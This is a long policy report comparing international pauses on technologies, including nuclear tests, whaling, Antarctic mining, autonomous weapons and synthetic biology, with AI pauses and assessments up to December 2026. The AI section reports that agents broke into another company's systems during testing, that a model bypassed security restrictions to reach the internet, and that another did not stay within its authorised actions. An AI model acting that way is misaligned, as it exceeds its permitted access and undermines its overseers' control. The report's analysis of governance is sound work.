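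The conference gave the expert group on autonomous weapons two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It did not agree on any pause. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement in place by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

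The members have moved from discussing whether to write rules to writing them, and the largest military powers are still taking part. But this took more than twelve years, and armies kept adding autonomous functions to their weapons during that time. The experts' consensus has the same weakness as INFCE's reports, which contained no dissent, because governments accepted the text while its legal effect was still undecided.

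The UN General Assembly takes votes, which show how much support a proposal has even when a few states block consensus elsewhere. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states supported a 2025 resolution urging the experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, according to the Red Cross, 163 states supported a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument. These votes put pressure on the few opponents but can't oblige them to act.

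Some observers and former officers now suggest a separate treaty process outside the consensus forum. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most of the world's countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

### The whaling vote

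Under its founding convention of 1946, the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. The change binds even members that voted against it, unless they formally object within a set period, usually 90 days.

In July 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, a majority of 78 per cent, with 5 abstentions. Two of the abstaining countries could have defeated the proposal by voting against it. Membership had more than doubled in the previous decade, partly because countries with no whaling industry, such as landlocked Switzerland, had joined. Deciding by vote gives each side a reason to recruit members, because a country that hunts no whales has the same vote as one with a whaling fleet.

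Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters, so the vote took effect for Japan only because of pressure from outside the commission.

The members had also promised that by 1990 they would comprehensively assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. The commission's scientists missed that date for most stocks, but by the early 1990s they had developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely take. They recommended it unanimously. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, Philip Hammond, the chairman of the scientific committee, resigned in protest.

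The commission accepted the method in principle in 1994 but wouldn't allow any catches until members had agreed on inspections and observers on ships. Those talks broke down in 2006. The scientists had answered the question behind the pause, but by then the majority no longer thought it was the right question, and many governments opposed commercial whaling however plentiful the whales were.

The 1982 pause on commercial whaling set catches at zero for the first season "and thereafter", so it continued unless three-quarters of the members voting agreed to change it. Just over a quarter could therefore keep in place a measure that had needed three-quarters to pass. In 2018 a Japanese plan to resume commercial whaling failed by 41 votes to 27. Its new catch limits would have needed a three-quarters majority.

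Countries that opposed the whaling moratorium found several ways around it. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its formal objection. Iceland left the convention in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan kept whaling under an exemption for scientific research until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the convention in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

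Still, commercial whalers killed more than ten thousand whales a year around 1980, and these three countries together have recently killed fewer than a thousand a year. Falling demand for whale meat explains some of the decline, but Japan also gave up Antarctic whaling when it left, and the moratorium has held for most members for four decades. Losing a few dissenters did limited damage because each could catch only so many whales, whereas one dissenter with mirror bacteria could do far more harm.

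### The 2025 votes on synthetic biology

In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) voted separately on a pause and on its main alternative. IUCN has more than 1,500 members, including 92 states, many government agencies, and well over a thousand private and Indigenous organisations. It cannot make law, but conservation bodies and governments often follow its policies.

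One proposal, Motion 133, called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species into natural ecosystems. Its sponsors, led by the French bee-protection group POLLINIS, argued that nobody could recall organisms that spread by themselves and that assessing cases one at a time would miss their combined effects. Members also had a softer title to consider, "Precautionary deferment", according to IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025). The other, Motion 87, was a policy for assessing each use of synthetic biology separately. Delegates considered merging the two but kept them separate.

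Members approved the policy on 14 October. The next day they debated at length whether the moratorium conflicted with the Convention on Biological Diversity, and narrowly agreed to end the debate. They then approved all five amendments to the moratorium but narrowly rejected the amended text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025).

The reported margins for the IUCN votes come from groups with a stake in the result. *Innovation Wins* (2025), by Revive & Restore, which funds genetic work on endangered species, puts support for the policy at 88 per cent. *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), by GMWatch, which opposes the technology, reports that the moratorium lost by one vote. Only IUCN members can see how each member voted, as IUCN's *Vote results* (2025) shows.

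These figures are hard to interpret without a breakdown by group, because IUCN counts governments separately from private and Indigenous organisations, and a motion needs a majority in both. A motion that most members supported could still fail by one vote in either group.

The double count stops governments from using IUCN's name for a policy that most conservation groups reject, and it stops the groups from outvoting the governments that would have to carry out the policy. But it doesn't require a separate majority of the people who live where scientists would release the organisms. Indigenous organisations, some of which had lobbied for the moratorium, vote with the much larger number of private ones.

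Members had worked on the policy for years. Revive & Restore counts more than 800 comments in two rounds of review, as well as a citizens' assembly. This work may explain the policy's broad support, though a text that defers each decision is also easier to support. IUCN said the policy neither supported nor opposed synthetic biology, but GMWatch called it a "global green light".

Neither vote determined what anyone may release. Two months before the votes, a non-profit group released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso for malaria research, and the authorities shut the project down a week later, according to Grist. A national government could end the work regardless of how the conservationists voted.

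### Whom a veto helps

Requiring consensus keeps powerful states in the process but lets any one of them block a decision. Voting produces decisions more easily, but states that are outvoted, or expect to be, may object, leave or never join. How serious each problem is depends on the number of participants and on what happens if they reach no decision.

If each of 128 states independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none objects is about 28 per cent (0.99 to the power of 128). With ten states it is about 90 per cent. Under a three-quarters rule, the larger group would almost never fail to adopt a text. Consensus is easier to reach in practice than this calculation implies, because governments influence one another and small states seldom like to block a text alone. The calculation still shows why large forums tend to produce weak wording, because diplomats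 have to keep removing whatever might cause an objection.

A veto helps whoever prefers the status quo. In the weapons talks, there is no special rule yet, so the veto helps the states that want none. In the Convention on Biological Diversity, a single member can now block an agreement to lift the pause on geoengineering.

Just over half of the treaty's 128 members, 66, were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The whaling commission's three-quarters rule would require 96 votes if every member voted, so the 66 might still have fallen short. Opponents would at least have known how many others they needed to persuade. But the United States and Russia might never have joined a forum that could vote to restrict their weapons.

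The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, combines consensus with majority voting. Members first try for consensus when they want to tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers. If that fails, two-thirds can decide, but only if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision then binds everyone, with no right to object. Members have always reached consensus, perhaps because a holdout knows it could lose a vote. They accepted this rule in a treaty they had already chosen to join, when substitutes for the gases were becoming available. It would be much harder to get governments to accept such a rule for a pause on a technology they consider vital to their security.

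### The case for a small group

If only a few states can deploy a technology, they could try to agree among themselves first. They would need fewer compromises, could watch each other more closely, and could share sensitive details that they would not give to 128 governments. The G8 countries, for example, held back nuclear exports while the much larger group of suppliers was still arguing about criteria.

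The pause on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean is an example of how such a group can grow. As the ice retreated, the five countries around that ocean promised in 2015 to keep their own boats out of its international waters. They then brought in China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, whose fleets could most easily have fished there. In 2018 the ten signed a binding agreement not to start commercial fishing for at least 16 years while they run a joint research programme. The agreement continues for further five-year periods unless a member objects. A single member can therefore end the pause, the reverse of the whaling rule, and this may have made it easier for the fishing powers to sign.

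They also gave up very little, since nobody was fishing there yet. States that already have a valuable technology are more likely to disagree over who gains from waiting.

Excluded countries have good reason to distrust a small group. Its members may be protecting a market as well as preventing harm, and they may write the rules without their customers, as the nuclear suppliers who met in London did. States able to use a technology may also be more willing to take a risk than the people exposed to it. If the countries able to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight met alone, they might agree to start doing so and leave others to cope with any change in rainfall.

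The list of capable states also changes. In 1977 few diplomats would have counted Pakistan among the future sources of enrichment technology, but within about a decade Khan's network was selling it to other countries. A small group that offers outsiders nothing gives them little reason not to sell such technology, so it needs a way to admit newcomers before they have any to sell.

Pausing a technology and assessing it don't require the same participants. Capable states could hold back their own technology while a broader body, including people from exposed countries, studies it and publishes its findings. Outsiders would have some influence over the evidence without each having a veto over the pause. This would work only if the capable states agreed to wait for the study and respond to it publicly.

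## How often a pause has ended in binding rules

Governments that pause a technology often say they want time to write proper rules, but few have gone on to write binding ones. The best-known successes are nuclear testing, where a 1958 pause was followed by a treaty in 1963, and Antarctic mining, where a 1977 pause was followed by a ban in 1991. Neither involved a commercial dual-use product. Nuclear tests served weapons programmes, and although American engineers hoped to dig harbours with nuclear explosives, nobody was selling the explosives. Antarctic minerals could have been sold, but no company was mining them, and the concern was environmental damage rather than military use.

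### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

By the late 1950s people in many countries were demanding that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stop testing nuclear weapons, mainly because of radioactive fallout. The governments first had to find out whether they could detect secret tests. Experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study this.

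The Conference of Experts agreed that a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could detect explosions in the air down to roughly one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. Underground tests were harder to identify because earthquakes also shake the ground. The experts thought the network could recognize most earthquakes that were as strong as an explosion of five kilotons or more. But 20 to 100 events a year would remain doubtful, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

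The day after the conference ended, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped without having signed an agreement. Each government had made its own promise and could withdraw it alone, and the detection network had not been built.

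The experts had relied heavily on one American underground test from 1957, and their agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the United States presented results from newer tests, which suggested that the same network could reliably identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. American physicists then calculated that a bomb set off in a large cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists disputed the new figures, and their government suspected that the Americans wanted inspectors in order to spy. In 1961 the United States and Britain asked for as many as 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three.

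France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and relations worsened. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and set off more than 50 bombs in just over two months, including the largest ever. It must have prepared for these tests while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. When the US Senate later considered the 1963 treaty, military leaders insisted that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice.

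The negotiators reached agreement once they stopped trying to ban all nuclear tests. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. In July they set aside underground tests, and in less than two weeks they finished a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The nuclear powers moved their testing underground, and well over half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963. But the treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had caused most of the public anger.

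Herzog and Parson think the moratorium helped by signalling cooperation and showing that the countries could manage without tests. But the treaty came nearly two years after the moratorium collapsed, and more tests were held in 1962 than in any other year. The experts' contribution is easier to trace, because they had already found in 1958 that underground tests were the hardest to identify.

A second round of pauses began when the Cold War ended, with a Soviet moratorium in 1991 and French and American ones in 1992. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. Several others, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, Herzog and Parson found that nearly all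 nuclear-armed states kept to their own moratoria. These have prevented more tests than the pause of 1958 did.

### Antarctic minerals

The countries that wrote the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left mining out because they thought it contentious and premature. In the 1970s oil companies became interested, though they were reluctant to invest without legal rules. In 1977 the treaty's 13 voting members urged their own citizens and other states to refrain from all mineral exploration and exploitation as long as the members were making progress towards the "timely adoption" of an agreed regime. The pause was voluntary and had no end date. Expert groups advised on the likely environmental effects, but the main work was negotiation.

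The members took until June 1988 to adopt a minerals convention. It would have allowed mining only after strict environmental assessment and only if the members agreed by consensus that a project would do no significant harm. It would also have banned mining in designated areas.

By then environmental groups were campaigning to make Antarctica a "world park". Two oil spills in early 1989, from a ship off the Antarctic Peninsula and from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, strengthened their case. Later that year, about a year after every negotiator had accepted the convention, Australia and France announced that they would not ratify it. It could not enter into force without them.

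The members then wrote the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which they signed in Madrid in October 1991 and which took effect in 1998. It forbids any mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although Herzog and Parson call it a fifty-year moratorium. From 2048, any voting member can call a review conference, which can propose changes without unanimous agreement. The ban stays until binding rules on mining are in force. At American insistence, the Protocol also lets any member withdraw on two years' notice if a change adopted by the conference has not taken effect three years later.

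The 1977 pause on Antarctic mining was supposed to last until governments agreed on how to mine, but they eventually agreed to ban mining instead. Companies had built no mines in the meantime, so they had none to lose when opinion changed. If companies had been drilling since 1977, Australia and France would probably have found it much harder to oppose mining.

### Radioactive waste at sea

Herzog and Parson also describe a less familiar case that comes closer to a pause-and-assess process. Several countries used to dump low-level radioactive waste in the ocean. After a campaign by Greenpeace, the members of the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium in 1983 and asked experts to assess the risk by 1985. The experts reached no conclusion on low-level waste. The members extended the pause indefinitely and appointed a new panel to consider political,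 legal, economic and social questions as well as scientific ones.

Over six years the panel found no evidence that dumping had caused significant harm, but it also stressed the importance of protecting the sea, so both sides quoted it. Other events decided the outcome. Britain had to stop dumping because its seafarers refused to load the waste. In 1993 Russia disclosed that the Soviet Union had routinely dumped waste despite its denials. In October of that year, Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. Japan and the United States came to support a permanent ban.

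The members amended the treaty in November 1993 to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste, with a review every 25 years. Five countries abstained, including Russia, Britain and France, but none voted against. Russia later accepted the ban, after Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant on land. The members had completed both the pause and the study before adopting the ban, but they did not base it on the experts' findings.

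### Fifteen pauses and four that never began

The table lists the pauses in order of their starting dates, followed by four proposals that nobody put into effect.

| What was deferred | By whom | Study | How they decided | Duration | Outcome | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Conference of Experts | Each government alone | 1958–1961 | Partial ban, 1963 | Treaty |
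| Recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists | Asilomar meeting | Broad agreement, with dissent | 1974–1975 | Safety guidelines | US funding condition |
| Reprocessing and plutonium fuel | US; Japan by agreement with it | INFCE | Each government, or the two jointly | 1977–1981 | Deferrals ended | None; later treaties permitted reprocessing |
| Antarctic mining | Antarctic Treaty members | Expert groups | Consensus | 1977–1991 | Ban | Treaty |
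| Dumping radioactive waste | London Convention members | Two expert reviews | Vote | 1983–1993 | Ban | Treaty amendment |
| Commercial whaling | Whaling commission | Assessment of stocks | Three-quarters vote | Since 1986 | Pause continues | Binding, except on objectors |
| Nuclear tests, second round | Most nuclear-armed states | Group of seismologists | Each government alone | Since 1991 | Pause mostly kept | 1996 treaty not in force |
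| Approval of modified crops | EU governments | No joint study | Blocking minority | 1998–2004 | Labelling and tracing rules | EU law |
| Sterile seeds | Biodiversity Convention members | Expert group and FAO | Consensus | Since 2000 | Pause continues | Recommendation |
| New transfers of enrichment and reprocessing | G8 | Separate IAEA study | Consensus | 2004–2011 | Export criteria | Political commitment |
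| Geoengineering | Biodiversity Convention members | Three studies | Consensus | Since 2010 | Pause continues | Non-binding guidance |
| H5N1 transmission research | Researchers | WHO and national reviews | The researchers | 2012–2013 | Work resumed | None |
| Funding for risky virus research | US government | Risk and benefit study | The government | 2014–2017 | Case-by-case review | US funding condition |
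| Central Arctic fishing | Five coastal states, then ten parties | Joint research, mostly afterwards | Consensus | 2015–2018 | Pause of 16 years or more | Treaty |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists | Their own review | No procedure | Since 2024 | Pause continues | Appeal |
| New nuclear fuel plants | Nobody | IAEA expert group | Consensus | – | Not adopted, 2005 | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Nobody | Government experts | Consensus | – | Talks continue | None |
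| Gene drives | Nobody | None specific to the pause | Consensus | – | Rejected, 2016 | None |
| Engineered wild species | Nobody | IUCN policy review | Majority in two groups | – | Rejected, 2025 | None |

Of the 15 pauses that began, four ended in a treaty or an amendment to one, three in domestic rules or EU law, and one in a political commitment, the nuclear suppliers' criteria of 2011. Five are still open, and two lapsed when the participants went back to work without a common rule. The treaty cases took three to 14 years from pause to signature.

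Some of these classifications are debatable. EU law rests on treaties and binds every member, so a lawyer might reasonably add the modified crops to the first group. The pause on whaling is legally binding, though no permanent rules have followed it. The deferrals around INFCE count as a lapse because the treaties that followed permitted reprocessing.

None of the four treaty cases concerned a dual-use product on sale. The two nuclear cases come closest. INFCE ended with no shared limit, and the G8 pause ended with a political commitment.

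Legal force is also only one measure of a rule. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, compares international bodies' responses to new technologies by scope (how much they cover) and depth (how precise and binding they are, and how well their implementation is supported). The 1963 treaty was deep but left out a whole class of tests. The Biodiversity Convention's decision on geoengineering covers a great deal but has little depth. It asked governments to consider a moratorium, and none has adopted one, according to SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, though Mexico has announced a ban on experiments. Rabitz assumes that broader and deeper responses generally work better, but allows that design details also matter.

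A treaty also tends to change how a pause can end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly explain how one member can leave. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Governments that want a pause to end once the evidence has been gathered would therefore have to add that condition themselves.

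### What the treaty cases have in common

Some pauses that ended in treaties involved few parties. Three governments negotiated the 1963 test ban treaty, and ten parties negotiated the Arctic one. The United States held back oil leases in a disputed area of the Gulf of Mexico from 1997 and signed a boundary treaty with Mexico in 2000. But a small group does not guarantee a treaty, since the G8's eight members produced none, and the London Convention succeeded with dozens. A small group can also leave out important governments. France and China stayed out of the 1963 treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

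Low investment seems to have been important in Antarctica and the central Arctic, where nobody had anything to shut down, but it explains other cases less well. The nuclear powers had spent enormous sums on weapons they needed to test, and they still signed. Hardly anyone had invested in sterile seeds, yet that pause remains a recommendation after more than 25 years. Governments may see too little at stake in a new technology to bother with a treaty. Rabitz, in *A theory of international technology regulation*, describes the difficulty as "too early or too late".

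How easily countries could switch to an alternative may explain which pauses led to binding rules better than how much money they had already spent. Weapons designers could keep testing underground, and countries that had dumped waste at sea could bury it on land. Japan and France saw no comparable substitute for plutonium in the 1970s, so they had much more to lose from a permanent limit.

In every treaty case, governments were negotiating or already had a treaty body that could change the rules. INFCE excluded negotiation, so governments had no text to sign when the experts finished. This is the clearest difference in the table, but it is partly true by definition, because a treaty has to be negotiated before anyone can sign it. Having a forum for negotiation is also not enough to produce a binding rule, since governments have discussed autonomous weapons alongside an expert study for more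 than twelve years without agreeing on one.

Herzog and Parson class four of their twelve moratoria as pure bargaining aids. Three of those, on nuclear tests, Gulf of Mexico leases and Antarctic claims, led to treaties. The fourth, on a type of trade complaint, was still being extended when they wrote. Their two pure risk-management cases, on recombinant DNA and virus research, are closer to a pause-and-assess process, and neither led to a treaty. A study alone is therefore probably not a good way to get binding rules.

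Countries could check one another's compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban and with the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which let members inspect one another's stations. But governments can evidently also agree on rules they can't verify, though they may have trouble getting everyone to keep them. They banned dumping radioactive waste at sea just after learning that the Soviet Union had done it secretly for years, and they signed the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the Soviet violations of that convention were exposed only by defectors, and that the United States rejected a proposed inspection method partly to protect companies' secrets. A rule that would be easy to verify doesn't always lead to a treaty, either. Reprocessing plants are large, and inspectors already visit many of them, yet their owners have never accepted a treaty against building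 more.

### How far the count can be trusted

Four of the 15 pauses ended in treaties, or about 27 per cent. Even if the 15 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 52 per cent. They are far from random, because they are the pauses that people wrote about. Herzog and Parson chose cases that had attracted wide debate and left out moratoria that were only proposed. Including the four failed proposals in the table lowers the rate to 21 per cent, and there must be many more such proposals.

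Other omissions could have the opposite effect. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* that people remember the dangerous weapons states built and forget those they planned but never built. States have abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need checking. His examples suggest that governments often hold back without a treaty, but they don't show that pauses lead to treaties.

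He also warns that motives are hard to establish. A government that gave up a weapon as too dangerous may look, decades later, as if it had found that the weapon didn't work. People can also misread the motives for an open-ended pause. *Moratoria in International Politics* compared the pauses on whaling and modified crops, both formally in place until more scientific evidence was available. It found that in practice the EU's pause on modified crops lowered political tension, while the whaling pause expressed moral condemnation of killing whales. For opponents of whaling, a pause that never leads to new rules may be a complete success.

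It is also unclear whether pauses lead to treaties or the desire for a treaty leads to pauses. In 1958 the governments paused nuclear tests as they began negotiating, and in 1977 the Antarctic Treaty members promised in the same document to hold back and to write rules. Governments that already want an agreement will find it easier to pause, so the treaty may reflect their willingness rather than the effect of the pause. By contrast, the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and then refused Russia's proposal for a moratorium on the same missiles, some of which it accused Russia of having already deployed.

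RSIS's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock* is more hopeful about such offers and regards moratoria as a useful first step when governments can't agree on a treaty. The nuclear test pauses of the 1990s are the best support for this view, because they have mostly held while the treaty has lacked the ratifications it needs. Showing that a pause causes binding rules, though, would require comparing governments that were equally willing to agree and differed only in whether they had paused first, and nobody has made that comparison.

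## Pauses, assessments and talks on AI up to December 2026

Every part of a pause-and-assess process existed for advanced AI by December 2026, but nobody had combined them. Companies delayed models and decided on their own when to release them. Scientists wrote international reports on the risks while development continued, and governments discussed those risks with one another without promising to slow down.

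Most of these events involve two American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude family of models), and frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. A developer releases a model by making it available outside the company, either through a paid service or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Models that companies and the US government held back

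In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Because the selected organisations were already using the model, the delay was closer to a pilot than a halt, and Anthropic could learn from real use.

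In June, the US government imposed its own deferral by suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic had chosen users by what they would do with the model, but the government restricted access by nationality, so the suspension was more like an export control than a pause for study.

OpenAI's pauses went further because they stopped training as well as release. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

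OpenAI stopped much more in September, after an internal model bypassed security restrictions and reached the internet without permission. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its ability to compete, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

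Late that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions show that developers can stop when they have reason to. But whoever imposed each deferral could also lift it without any outside body's agreement that the problem was solved. The bird flu researchers ended their own moratorium the same way in 2013, though they could cite recommendations from the World Health Organization.

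### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous amount of data. No accident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human intentions and values. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

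Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Anthropic was also moving dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees too, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

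The company added an experimental rule for later models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei meant this as a first measure to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, perhaps with less and less human involvement. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

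Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see when training began. But it accepted that the company had postponed something, because Anthropic had earlier disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. It is better evidence of a delay than a press announcement, but it can't show whether six weeks was long enough for the work.

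The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, although some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company that evening.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks in a year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as it did the year before.

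### International reports on AI

The main joint studies began in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments, including those of the United States and China, commissioned a report on the state of the science. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the resulting International AI Safety Report. He published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, working with about 100 experts on each.

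About 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could nominate people to an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided on the text. They therefore didn't need governments to agree, and could openly describe disagreements between scientists, which INFCE's groups had not done. They made no policy recommendations.

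The first edition of the report described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for firm evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the governments that commissioned the report had not arranged a deferral to gather the missing evidence.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up, without a vote, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel is to produce a yearly summary of the evidence, and the summary should be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

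In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's first members by 117 votes to two. The United States, which has the leading developers of the technology the panel was to assess, voted against, as did Paraguay. The panel can still study public evidence, but it has no right to examine an unreleased model.

The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's work. The Assembly scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The chairs summarize each meeting, and after the second they are to consult governments on common understandings. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military uses of AI, which made them easier for every government to accept but leaves out one of the two kinds of use that make AI dual-use.

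All of this gives governments a shared account of the evidence, which is more than they had in 2023. But as with the climate panel's reports, nothing is held back until the findings are published. A yearly report may also be out of date by then. Cash and colleagues would call this a problem of salience, because the most important decisions are about particular models and developers make them within weeks.

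### Testing before release

Government institutes are closer to those decisions because they test individual models. Britain set up the first after the Bletchley summit, and the United States followed in early 2024. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* (2024).

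That August, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American institute access to their main models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that these agreements were not legally binding. The two governments' institutes then jointly tested models from both companies before release, but neither institute could forbid a release, and the companies set the timetable.

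Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both belong to an international network of about ten members, including Japan, Canada and the European Union but not China.

One government can easily interrupt this arrangement. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic therefore stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. For a time, Britain's institute, the best funded of its kind, could not test one of the models it most needed to examine.

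The US government reversed the decision in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

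Most countries have no frontier AI developer and depend on access that the companies, or the governments that regulate them, can withdraw. INFCE's participants were less dependent. Several had their own reprocessing plants and reactors, so the United States could not have ended the study by withholding American data.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

The US government prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is not legally enforceable, and no foreign government took part.

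Trump then set up a task force. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A joint process lacks a trigger, among other things, and these reports could serve as one if Washington shared them with other governments.

France tried to bring companies and several governments into one agreement. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting, partly by video, that ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. About 50 people took part, including leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US treasury secretary and executives of seven AI companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the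 French communiqué.

Governments, developers and researchers promised to create a common framework for evaluating models, building on the work of the institutes' network. Their tests are to cover malicious use, especially cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of a system. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

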